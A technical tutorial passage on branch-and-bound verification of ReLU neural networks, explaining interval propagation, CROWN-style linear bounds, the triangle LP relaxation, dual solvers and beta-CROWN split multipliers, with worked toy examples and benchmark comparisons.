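# Tight bounds or more subproblems: the cost of bounding in branch-and-bound neural network verification

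## What a subproblem bound does and what it costs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region. For example, the region might contain all the images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property might be that the network gives them all the same label. Testing cannot settle this because the region holds far more inputs than anyone could try. A verifier instead uses calculation to either prove the property or find a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails.

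The strongest verifiers of recent years use branch and bound, a method that dates from work on integer programming around 1960. They split the problem into subproblems and compute a lower bound on the network's output for each one. Tight bounds take time to compute, so a verifier can compute tight bounds for a few subproblems or loose bounds for many. It is often hard to tell beforehand which will finish first.

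### The problem in canonical form

Properties come in many shapes, so a verifier first converts them to a single one. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give the usual recipe. If the property requires c·y > b of the network's outputs y, one appends a linear layer with weights c and bias −b. The extended network f has a single output, which is positive exactly where the property holds. Keeping a label fixed takes several inequalities, one for each rival label, and a few max-pooling units (units that output the largest of their inputs) merge these into one. The task is then always to show that

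min f(x) > 0, where x ranges over the input region.

The activation function between the network's linear layers makes this minimum hard to find. The usual one is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which outputs 0 for a negative input z and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without ReLUs, and with an input region defined by linear inequalities, the problem would be a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and which standard solvers handle well. With ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

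If the input of a ReLU stays positive or stays negative over the whole region, the ReLU is linear there. An unstable ReLU is one whose input can take both signs. (Bunel and colleagues call it "unfixed"; Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call it "ambiguous".) Splitting an unstable ReLU creates two children, one where it is inactive (its input is at most 0) and one where it is active (its input is at least 0), so it is linear in both. A subproblem, or node of the search tree, is the original problem together with the splits made so far.

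Verifiers can also split the input region, for instance by halving the range of one input. This works well for networks with few inputs, but Lu and Kumar note that splitting ReLUs is more effective for large networks.

### The loop

The verifier first computes a lower bound on f over the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the verifier has proved the property. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits it and bounds both children. It discards any child with a positive bound, since that part is proved, and adds any remaining child to a list. Then it takes a subproblem off the list and splits it in the same way. Bunel and colleagues always take the one with the lowest bound. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. It also evaluates f at particular inputs along the way, and if an output is negative, that input is a counterexample and the verifier can stop.

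A negative lower bound may only mean that the bound is loose, so it does not prove that a counterexample exists. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this case a false alarm, and the verifier splits subproblems to eliminate false alarms. Splitting ends in theory, because once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU along a branch, the network is linear there and an LP gives the exact minimum. But k unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations of splits, so the verifier needs to discard subproblems long before that point.

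Bunel and colleagues have a toy network that shows the loop at work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs. The first ReLU receives z = x₁ + x₂ and the second receives −z. The output is minus the sum of the two ReLUs, and the property is that the output exceeds −5. In canonical form,

f = 5 − max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0).

This is just 5 − |z|. Since z lies between −4 and 4, the true minimum is 1 and the property holds.

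The fastest way to bound f is interval propagation, which bounds each layer by a box computed from the previous layer's box. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 4, so f is at least 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. This bound is too low because it assumes both ReLUs can reach 4 at once, which no input allows. The verifier therefore splits the first ReLU. In the inactive child, that ReLU outputs 0, so the bound rises to 1 and the verifier discards the child. In the active child, the bound is still −3 because the split doesn't change the boxes for x₁ and x₂. The verifier then splits the second ReLU in the active child, and the new inactive child again has a bound of 1. In the last child, both ReLUs are active. Interval propagation would still return −3, but no unstable ReLU remains, so a small LP finds the exact value, 5. The proof takes five subproblems, counting the root.

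An LP at the root proves the property without splitting. If the solver replaces each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph, it gets a lower bound of 1. The choice is therefore between four rounds of trivial arithmetic with a small LP at the end, and one larger LP at the start. This choice hardly matters for a network this small, but with thousands of ReLUs it can determine whether the solver finishes the proof before timing out.

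### Final bounds and intermediate bounds

Each subproblem has one final bound, which is a lower bound on f over that subproblem. The verifier uses the sign of this bound to decide whether it can discard the subproblem. Tightness is how close the bound is to the true minimum of f over the subproblem.

To compute a final bound, however, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on the input of each hidden ReLU. These intermediate bounds determine which ReLUs are unstable and set the shape of the relaxation, the convex region that replaces an unstable ReLU.

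The toy network shows how much the LP's result depends on the intermediate bounds. The LP caps each ReLU's output by the straight line between its values at the two ends of its input range. With a range of −4 to 4, the caps are (z + 4)/2 for the first ReLU and (4 − z)/2 for the second. They add up to 4 for every z, which is why the LP finds the true minimum of 1. Suppose an earlier computation had instead given −8 to 8, a valid range but twice as wide as necessary. The caps would then add up to 8 and the LP would return −3, which is no better than interval propagation even though the LP is solved exactly.

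The two kinds of bound differ greatly in number. The larger of the two image networks that Bunel and colleagues tested, a classifier of handwritten digits, has 4,804 ReLUs. The inputs of the 3,136 in the first layer are linear functions of the pixels, so before any split plain arithmetic bounds them exactly. The remaining 1,668 would need 3,336 LPs, two each, against a single LP for the final bound. The paper puts the time for one LP on this network at more than 2 seconds. At that price the intermediate bounds of one subproblem would take nearly two hours, and the limit for a whole property was one hour. (This overstates the cost somewhat, because an LP that stops at an early layer is smaller than one for the output.)

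Verifiers therefore usually compromise, as Lu and Kumar describe, by computing rough intermediate bounds, because there are so many, and a tight final bound, because it alone decides what the verifier can discard. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) give the same reason in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* and warn that intermediate bounds can easily become the bottleneck. By 2025 implementations had taken the compromise further. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) in *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations compute the intermediate bounds once, at the root, and afterwards optimise only the final bound.

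This shifts the computing time but doesn't eliminate it. One method Bunel and colleagues tested on the digit network used intermediate bounds that were quick to compute and solved one LP per subproblem for the final bound. At 2 seconds per LP, it could bound at most 1,800 subproblems in an hour. The paper elsewhere gives 5 seconds per LP, which lowers the limit to 720. On a reduced version of the network, with 1,226 ReLUs, an LP took 0.17 seconds, which raises the limit to about 21,000.

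### Two factors of the running time

The total time is a product:

total time = number of subproblems × average time per subproblem.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems, since the verifier can discard subproblems nearer the root, but they usually increase the time spent on each one. The inverse of this time is the throughput, the number of subproblems bounded per second. A bound that takes k times as long to compute therefore reduces the total time only if it cuts the number of subproblems by more than a factor of k. In a balanced tree, each extra level doubles the number of nodes, so a bound that takes a thousand times as long has to end the branches about ten levels sooner, which tighter bounds sometimes achieve.

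In Bunel and colleagues' experiments on small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, two of the methods, Planet and reluBaB, split ReLUs by the same rule and used the same convex relaxation. Planet, an earlier tool, kept its intermediate bounds, while reluBaB recomputed all of them by LP after every split. On a subset of 20 properties, using a single core of an Intel i7-5930K processor, Planet spent 1.5 milliseconds per subproblem and reluBaB 1.69 seconds, over a thousand times as long. Yet reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet on the full set. The two programs also differ in language and LP solver, but the gap in time per subproblem is so wide that reluBaB's much smaller search trees must account for most of the result.

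The result was the opposite on the digit networks. Bunel and colleagues first tried properties that a commercial mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds, and reluBaB settled none of them in that time.

More recently, Zhou and colleagues tightened bounds inside each subproblem in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of possible inputs, which takes little computation. Complete clipping also improves the bounds of individual neurons, which takes more. The figures below are for two benchmarks from the field's annual competition, on which the verifier splits the input region. Both variants proved the same number of properties on each benchmark. The last column is the third divided by the fourth.

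| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time (s) | Subproblems per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 675,000 |
| lsnc | complete | 5,334,421 | 84.30 | 63,000 |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 | 1,970 |
| nn4sys | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 | 750 |

On lsnc, each subproblem took about 10.7 times as long with complete clipping, but there were 12.4 times fewer of them, so the run was slightly faster. On nn4sys, each subproblem took 2.6 times as long and there were only 7% fewer, so the run took more than twice as long. Comparing the two methods only by the size of the search tree would favor complete clipping on both benchmarks. Papers on verification often headline the reduction in subproblems, but without the running time, readers can tell little about speed from it.

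In the limiting case, the bound is so tight that the tree never grows beyond its root. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a result close to this. On its benchmarks, the new bound without any splitting did better than strong verifiers that had 150 seconds per instance to branch. It is an open question whether this holds for networks chosen by other groups.

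All of this applies to true properties, for which the verifier has to discard every subproblem. Tight bounds matter less when the property is false, because the search ends at the first counterexample and a lower bound is not itself a counterexample. They still help the verifier discard parts of the tree that contain no counterexample, and they guide searches that explore the subproblem with the lowest bound first. Some verifiers look for counterexamples before they compute any bounds. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property.

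### From one LP at a time to batches on a GPU

Until about 2020, the typical complete verifier solved LPs on a CPU throughout its search. Reluplex and Planet (both 2017), Neurify (2018) and the methods of Bunel and colleagues all work this way. ReluVal (2018), which propagates linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, was an early exception. Bunel and colleagues named the LPs as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. De Palma and colleagues then replaced the off-the-shelf solver with an iterative one that ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and handled several hundred LPs at once. Together with a new rule for choosing splits, this cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. Later verifiers mostly replaced the LP with linear bound propagation, which bounds the output by a linear function of the input in one backward pass through the network and suits a GPU even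 better. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which combines such propagation with branch and bound, took first place among seven ranked tools. But NeuralSAT, in second place, still calls a commercial LP solver. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the state of the art as bound propagation over many subproblems in parallel.

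## From intervals to linear programs: how a subproblem is bounded

Interval propagation takes little more computation than one evaluation of the network, while the LP requires a general-purpose solver. Most of the bounds that verifiers use today fall between these two in both computation time and tightness. They can all start from the same intermediate bounds, but they differ in how much of the relations between neurons they keep.

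A network small enough to work through by hand shows the differences. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLUs:

f = 1.25 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 2 max(x₁, 0).

Its true minimum is 0.25, at x₁ = 0 with x₂ at either end of its range, so the property f > 0 holds. The three ReLUs have inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ and outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. Inputs z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, and z₃ ranges from −1 to 1. These intermediate bounds are exact, so any looseness in the final bounds below comes from the method used to compute them.

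### Interval propagation

Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and each entry of x lies between known ends l and u. To make z as small as possible, one takes the lower end wherever the weight is positive and the upper end wherever it is negative:

lower end of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper end of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then replaces each negative endpoint with 0. Repeating these two steps through the layers gives all the intermediate bounds and the final bound in a single forward pass, which takes roughly twice the computation of running the network on one input.

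In the example, y₁ and y₂ lie between 0 and 2 and y₃ lies between 0 and 1, so

f ≥ 1.25 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2.75.

This bound is 3 below the true minimum. As in the earlier toy network, it combines extreme values that no single input produces together. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the boxes widen from one layer to the next.

### Linear bound propagation with fixed slopes

Linear bound propagation tracks how the output depends on earlier neurons, so that terms can cancel. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which works backwards from the output. The procedure starts with f as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU output y with a linear function of that ReLU's input z, chosen so that the replacement never increases the expression. Then it substitutes the linear layer that computes z, which gives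 a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats these two steps until only the network's input x remains.

Only unstable ReLUs lose anything in this step. For one with input range l to u, the replacement depends on the sign of y's coefficient c:

- If c is negative, the expression needs an upper bound on y. The best linear one is the cap that the LP also uses: y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
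- If c is positive, the expression needs a lower bound on y. Any line y ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, since αz is at most 0 for negative z and at most z for positive z.

The pass ends with f(x) ≥ a·x + d for some vector a and number d. If the input region is a box of radius ε around a point x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + d, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. If the region is a ball instead, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁.

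In the example, y₁ and y₂ have negative coefficients. Their caps are z₁/2 + 1 and z₂/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2 because x₂ cancels. The coefficient of y₃ is positive, so αx₁ replaces it. Altogether

f ≥ 1.25 − (x₁ + 2) + 2αx₁ = −0.75 + (2α − 1)x₁,

and the minimum over x₁ between −1 and 1 is −0.75 − |2α − 1|. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −1.75. With α = 1/2 it is −0.75.

The best-known methods of this family differ mainly in how they choose α. Wong and Kolter's method (2018) uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the cap. CROWN (2018) uses 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the cap. Xu and colleagues describe CROWN and DeepPoly (2019) as examples of the same backward procedure.

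In the example, Wong and Kolter's slope is 1/2 and gives a bound of −0.75, while CROWN's is 1 and gives −1.75. The area rule doesn't favor either slope, because every slope leaves the same area when a range is symmetric around 0, but the bounds still differ by as much as 1. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses x₁, which can't be determined from the range of a single neuron. CROWN usually does better on real networks, as the CIFAR-10 experiment below confirms.

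Once the intermediate bounds are known, each final bound takes one backward pass. The same procedure can compute the intermediate bounds by treating each hidden neuron as the output. It must go layer by layer, because relaxing a layer requires that layer's bounds, but it can process all the neurons in a layer as a single batch. Every method in the family gives valid bounds, so a verifier can also run two of them and keep the better result for each layer.

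A ReLU's output y is at least 0 and at least its input z. A linear lower bound with a fixed slope can match only one of these constraints, either y ≥ 0 with slope 0 or y ≥ z with slope 1. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the bound is tight only at z = 0.

### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps both facts, together with the cap:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the convex region used in the LP for the earlier toy network. The LP imposes them on every unstable ReLU and keeps the linear layers as equations. This formulation is also known as the Planet relaxation, after the 2017 verifier that introduced it. Its numbers of variables and constraints grow linearly with the number of neurons. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) called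 it the tightest relaxation of linear size published up to then.

The same triangle can be derived from a mixed-integer formulation, which represents a ReLU exactly using a variable t that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active) and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut and y ≤ z − l(1 − t). If t may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest y these constraints permit occurs where the two upper limits on y are equal, at t = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this into y ≤ ut gives the cap. The triangle LP is therefore the mixed-integer formulation without the integer requirement, as De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*.

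On the example, the LP can use y₃ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ x₁ together. With the two caps as before,

f ≥ −0.75 − x₁ + 2 max(x₁, 0) = −0.75 + |x₁|,

so the minimum is −0.75, at x₁ = 0. The cost is one solver call for the final bound. The solver also returns the input at which it found the minimum. A verifier can run the real network on that input to see whether it is a counterexample.

The LP's solution shows why the bound is still 1 below the true minimum. At x₁ = 0, the caps permit y₁ + y₂ = 2, but the real outputs are max(x₂, 0) and max(−x₂, 0), which add up to |x₂| and so never exceed 1. The LP constrains each ReLU to its own triangle but doesn't constrain the two jointly. Every method that relaxes each ReLU separately has this limitation, which researchers call the convex barrier. Overcoming it requires either splits or constraints that involve several neurons at once.

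### Slopes are dual variables of the LP

In the example, the best slope gives exactly the LP's value, and this is no accident. Take one unstable ReLU whose output y has a positive coefficient c. The LP has to make cy small subject to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Its dual attaches a non-negative multiplier to each of these constraints, p to the first and s to the second, and subtracts the products from the objective:

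cy − py − s(y − z).

Wherever the constraints hold, the subtracted terms are at least 0, so this expression is at most cy. If we then let y take any value, the expression has a finite minimum only when p + s = c, which cancels the y terms and leaves sz. Setting α = s/c turns sz into cαz, the same replacement that linear bound propagation makes. The slope α is therefore the share of c that goes to the constraint y ≥ z. A slope of 1 uses only that constraint, a slope of 0 uses only y ≥ 0, and a slope in between uses both.

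A fixed-slope method therefore evaluates the dual of the LP at a single point, which it picks by a rule of thumb. The obvious improvement is to search for a better point:

final bound = max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1,

where L(x, α) is the linear function that the backward pass produces. The inner minimum has the closed form given above, so a program can differentiate the bound with respect to all the slopes at once and move them uphill by gradient ascent. Each step costs one backward pass plus the computation of its gradient.

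In the example, gradient ascent starts from CROWN's slope of α = 1, where the bound is −1.75. Reducing α by a small amount raises the bound by twice that amount. With a step size of 1/8, the first two steps move α to 0.75 and then 0.5, which raises the bound to −1.25 and then −0.75. Further steps cannot improve the bound, because −0.75 is the LP's value.

Wong and Kolter's slope was optimal from the start only because the ranges in the example are symmetric. If x₁ instead lies between −0.5 and 1, then z₁ and z₂ range from −1.5 to 2, the caps add up to (8x₁ + 12)/7, and the best slope is 4/7, which gives a bound of −0.46. Wong and Kolter's rule gives a slope of 2/3 and a bound of −0.56. CROWN still uses a slope of 1, which gives a bound of −0.89.

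In a deeper network, the coefficient c at one layer depends on the slopes at later layers, so the slopes have to be chosen together. Xu and colleagues explain, drawing on a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues, that the best slopes still give the same final bound as the LP, provided both use the same intermediate bounds. A few dozen steps of gradient ascent may not reach those slopes. The LP treats the intermediate bounds as fixed, whereas slopes can also tighten them, so optimising everything jointly can produce a final bound above the LP's. A split adds a constraint that needs its own dual variable, the split multiplier.

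Working on the dual gives a verifier a valid lower bound on f before the LP is fully solved, because every choice of slopes yields one. A method that approaches the LP's minimum from above, through points that satisfy all the constraints, gives no lower bound until it finishes, since the value at any such point may be well above the minimum. With the dual, the verifier can stop anywhere between a single pass and a fully solved LP. It can stop as soon as the bound turns positive, split the subproblem when progress slows, or decide in advance how much time to spend on it.

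### Dual solvers

Besides slopes, researchers have used other variables to parametrise and optimise the dual. For each hidden layer k, zₖ denotes the inputs of its ReLUs and yₖ their outputs, and y₀ is the network's input x.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used Lagrangian relaxation. It removes the equations that tie the network together and charges a price for violating them:

d(μ, λ) = min of f + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖyₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(yₖ − max(zₖ, 0)).

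In this minimum, each hidden z and y varies freely within its own interval, x varies within the input region, and f is a linear function of the last layer's outputs. The multipliers μ weight violations of the linear-layer constraints, and λ weights violations of the ReLU constraints. The minimum is a valid lower bound for any μ and λ.

Bunel and colleagues' decomposition paper cuts the network in a different place. It gives each zₖ two copies. Copy A obeys the linear layer that computes it, and copy B obeys, together with yₖ, the triangle relaxation of the ReLU. Multipliers ρ then price the disagreement between the copies:

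q(ρ) = min of f + Σ ρₖ·(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ).

This minimum splits into small independent problems with explicit solutions. Each input coordinate is set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. Each unstable ReLU requires minimizing a linear function over a triangle, and the minimum lies at a corner, so only the three corners need to be evaluated. The matrix products are the same as those in an ordinary forward pass and in the backward pass used in training, so deep-learning software can run them efficiently. This includes the products for convolutional layers, which standard LP solvers often treat as general matrices.

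If the two copies agree, the solution to the relaxed problem is consistent. If they disagree, the difference zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ is a supergradient (the analogue of a gradient for a concave function with kinks) and gives the direction in which to change ρₖ.

In the example, the decomposition with ρ = (0, 0, 0) gives the interval bound, −2.75. With ρ = (1/2, 1/2, −2α), it gives −0.75 − |2α − 1|, the bound from linear propagation with slope α. If the solver starts from CROWN's point, (1/2, 1/2, −2), copy A sets x₁ to −1, so its z₃ is −1, while copy B sets z₃ to 0 or 1, which give the same value. Copy B's z₃ is larger than copy A's in either case, so the solver raises the third multiplier from −2 towards −1, where the bound is −0.75.

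De Palma and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for ReLU networks in general. Interval propagation sets all the multipliers to 0, and one backward pass converts any bound from linear propagation into a starting point for either dual. A dual solver can therefore start from CROWN's bound and use all its time to improve it. A supergradient step may overshoot and temporarily lower the bound, but every step gives a valid bound, so the program can keep the best one.

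Both duals equal the triangle LP at their optimum, but their bounds can differ before then. Bunel and colleagues show that, for any μ and λ, using μ as the multipliers of the decomposition gives a bound at least as tight as Lagrangian relaxation does. This is because relaxation lets a ReLU's input and output vary independently and uses λ to penalize the mismatch, while decomposition keeps the constraint that links them. In the example, the best choice of μ is (1/2, 1/2, −1). With this μ and λ = 0, Lagrangian relaxation returns −5.75, which is worse than interval propagation, because each y takes the value that lowers the bound most, regardless of z. The decomposition returns −0.75 with the same μ. Relaxation would reach the same value if the solver found a good λ.

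A second solver for the decomposition, the proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between the copies, so the inner minimum no longer has an explicit solution. The method approximates it with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly minimises a linear approximation and moves part of the way to the result. It does this layer by layer, and a formula gives the optimal length of each step, whereas the supergradient method needs a hand-tuned schedule of step sizes. However, each iteration of the proximal method requires more computation.

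For the example, the final bounds and the work behind them compare as follows, with the intermediate bounds given.

| Method | Work for one final bound | Bound at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | one forward pass | −2.75 |
| CROWN (slope 1) | one backward pass | −1.75 |
| Wong and Kolter (slope 1/2) | one backward pass | −0.75 |
| Optimised slopes | one backward pass and its gradient, per step | −0.75 at the optimum |
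| Lagrangian relaxation or decomposition | about one forward and one backward pass, per step | −0.75 at the optimum |
| Triangle LP | one solver call | −0.75 |
| True minimum | | 0.25 |

### Speed and tightness on CIFAR-10

Any of these methods finishes immediately on a network with three ReLUs. In 2021, De Palma and colleagues compared most of them, without any splitting, on a network of more realistic size, with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 6,244 ReLUs. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, then computed bounds for changes of up to 12/255.

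For each test image, they computed upper bounds on nine margins, each the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. This is the same calculation as a lower bound with the signs reversed. All the methods received the same intermediate bounds, the better of CROWN and Wong-Kolter at each layer, so they differed only in how they computed the final bound.

The one-pass methods were interval propagation, Wong-Kolter and CROWN. The iterative ones were Dvijotham and colleagues' Lagrangian relaxation and the two solvers for the decomposition, all starting from CROWN. The researchers set the iteration counts so that the three iterative solvers took the same average time at each of three time budgets. These methods ran on one Nvidia Titan V, a GPU from 2017. The reference was Gurobi, a commercial solver, which solved the triangle LP to completion on four cores of an Intel i9-7900X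 processor. It reused its solution for one margin as the starting point for the next.

De Palma and colleagues plot the distributions of the gaps between each method's bounds and the LP's value. Interval propagation was fastest, but its bounds were consistently very loose. Wong-Kolter and CROWN took about equally long, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average. The iterative solvers came closer to the LP's value. A few iterations eliminated the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and more iterations improved the average considerably. Given equal time, the supergradient solver for the decomposition was consistently tighter than Lagrangian relaxation, and the proximal solver was tighter still on average. Gurobi gave the best bounds but was extremely slow.

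The researchers estimated that the dual solvers took about three orders of magnitude more time than CROWN to achieve this gain over it. A root experiment alone is not enough to determine whether smaller search trees would save enough time to make up for that.

They also tried to make Gurobi faster by stopping it at the first iteration to finish after the time that 400 iterations of the proximal solver would have taken. Its bounds became significantly worse, but the running time hardly fell. Gurobi was using the dual simplex method, which moves between corner points of the dual problem, so its intermediate values are valid bounds, as with the other dual methods. But each simplex iteration on an LP of this size is slow, so the solver completes few of them before the time limit and overshoots it while finishing the last. The GPU solvers take many small, fast steps and make most of their progress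 early. Stopping an LP solver early is therefore a poor substitute for using a dual solver, even though both work on the same dual.

The results held under some variation. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment, with looser intermediate bounds and Wong-Kolter as the starting point, and found the same order among the iterative solvers. De Palma and colleagues also tested a network with ordinary training, for changes of up to 5/255. Decomposition had a larger advantage on that network, and Lagrangian relaxation was still rather loose for some properties after 1,040 iterations.

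The speed comparison with Gurobi, though, reflects differences in both algorithm and hardware. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that suitability for GPUs is a big part of the dual methods' advantage, and the experiment doesn't show how these methods would compare with Gurobi on the same four cores. It also omits optimised slopes, which Xu and colleagues were developing at about the same time. The comparisons among the GPU methods are more reliable because those methods shared both hardware and software.

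### Which bounds current verifiers use

Optimising the slopes is now standard among the leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, is named after the slopes (α) and the split multipliers (β). It computes its final bounds by linear propagation with a limited number of ascent steps, which puts it in the middle of the range from intervals to linear programs. NeuralSAT still uses LPs.

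## Making fast bounds use the split constraints

With the best slopes, linear bound propagation matches the triangle LP at the root of the search tree, but it can fall behind after the first split. A split makes one ReLU linear and removes every network input for which that ReLU's input, z, has the wrong sign. An LP uses both effects because the solver takes the split as a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. Plain propagation uses only the first effect. It replaces the split ReLU with an exact line, z or 0, but still minimises over the whole input region.

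### What plain propagation loses

The three-ReLU network from the previous section shows the loss:

f = 1.25 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 2 max(x₁, 0).

Its root bound with the best slope is −0.75. Suppose the verifier splits the third ReLU and keeps the root's intermediate bounds. In the active child, the third ReLU outputs x₁ and the caps on the other two still add up to x₁ + 2, so

f ≥ 1.25 − (x₁ + 2) + 2x₁ = −0.75 + x₁.

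Since x₁ is at least 0 in this child, the LP returns −0.75. Plain propagation lets x₁ fall to −1 and returns −1.75, which is worse than the parent's bound. At the root the verifier could choose a slope of 1/2 for this ReLU, whereas the split forces the slope to 1. The verifier can keep the parent's −0.75, which also holds for the child, but then the split has gained it nothing. (The LP gains nothing from this particular split either, though it doesn't lose ground.)

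Further splits don't solve this problem. Suppose the verifier fixes the three ReLUs as active, inactive and active. The network is now linear, with f = 1.25 + x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the whole box is −0.75, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. That input violates x₁ ≥ 0, so it lies outside the subproblem, where the true minimum is 0.25. Plain propagation still returns −0.75, and no unstable ReLU is left to split.

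Three ReLUs give eight such leaves:

| ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 | f in the leaf | Minimum over the whole box | Minimum within the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, active, active | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| inactive, inactive, inactive | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| active, inactive, active | 1.25 + x₁ − x₂ | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| active, inactive, inactive | 1.25 − x₁ − x₂ | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| inactive, active, active | 1.25 + x₁ + x₂ | −0.75 | 0.25 |
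| inactive, active, inactive | 1.25 − x₁ + x₂ | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| active, active, inactive | 1.25 − 2x₁ | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| inactive, inactive, active | 1.25 + 2x₁ | −0.75 | 1.25 |

Plain propagation proves only the first two. A verifier that relied on it alone would never prove this property, even though it is true and the network has only three ReLUs.

In the last two leaves, only the input x₁ = x₂ = 0 satisfies all three splits. If "inactive" meant strictly below 0, as it does in Xu and colleagues' paper, these leaves would be empty. Their paper gives a smaller example, the network max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 1, whose output is always 0. If the verifier fixes one ReLU as active and the other as inactive, the output becomes x or −x, and propagation gives a lower bound of −1 in both cases. Both subproblems are empty, since x cannot be negative and non-negative at once, but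 they stay on the list and the verifier cannot prove that the output is at least 0.

### Calling an LP only when the search is stuck

Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain propagation is incomplete, meaning that it may never settle a property. To fix this, they kept propagation as the main bounding method and added an LP solver as a fallback. They argue that the LP is necessary only when further splits stop improving the bounds or no unstable ReLU remains.

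Their algorithm passes its unproved subproblems to the LP solver once the list reaches 12,000, a threshold they chose because of GPU memory. It also gives the solver intermediate bounds from propagation with optimised slopes. If the LP proves a subproblem or finds it empty, the algorithm then tries the LP on the parent. If that succeeds too, it can discard everything below the parent, so one extra LP may remove a large part of the tree.

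The paper's completeness theorem requires an LP only to detect empty leaves, and its proof assumes that propagation finds the exact minimum in all the others. The leaf with f = 1.25 + x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample to this assumption, because it isn't empty and propagation is off by 1. The algorithm's LP calls compute a bound as well as testing for emptiness, so the verifier is still complete if it makes such a call for every leaf that propagation cannot prove.

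A more practical weakness of the fallback is that it comes late. Until the list is full, the verifier computes every bound without the split constraints, so it splits subproblems that it could have discarded by solving an LP.

### A multiplier for every split

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the LP by bringing the split constraints into the backward pass. This is still the usual method; *Closing the Loop* gives it as the way to make propagation use neuron splits.

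For each split ReLU, with input z, the verifier picks a split multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds a term to the expression it is bounding:

- −βz if the ReLU is active (z ≥ 0)
- +βz if the ReLU is inactive (z ≤ 0)

Within the subproblem both terms are at most 0, so the new expression never exceeds the old one, and a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on f. When β is positive, the term is positive at inputs that violate the split, so it raises the expression at exactly the inputs outside the subproblem that plain propagation also covers. The verifier can now drop the constraint and minimise over the whole box, which is easy.

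In the leaf above, a multiplier on x₁ ≥ 0 gives

f − βx₁ = 1.25 + (1 − β)x₁ − x₂,

and the minimum over the box is 0.25 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.75, and with β = 1 it is the true minimum, 0.25. A multiplier that is too large also does harm, since β = 2 gives −0.75 again. Multipliers on the other two splits don't help in this leaf, because the troublesome input, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, satisfies both of those constraints.

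In a deeper network the backward pass adds these terms layer by layer. Let A be the row of coefficients that the expression has on the outputs of layer k. The pass then takes three steps:

1. It replaces each ReLU with a line, as plain propagation does. The coefficients on the layer's inputs are now AD, where D is a diagonal matrix of the lines' slopes.
2. It adds the multipliers, which gives AD + βᵀS. The diagonal matrix S has −1 for an active split, +1 for an inactive split and 0 for every other ReLU.
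3. It substitutes the linear layer with weights W, so the coefficients on the previous layer's outputs are (AD + βᵀS)W.

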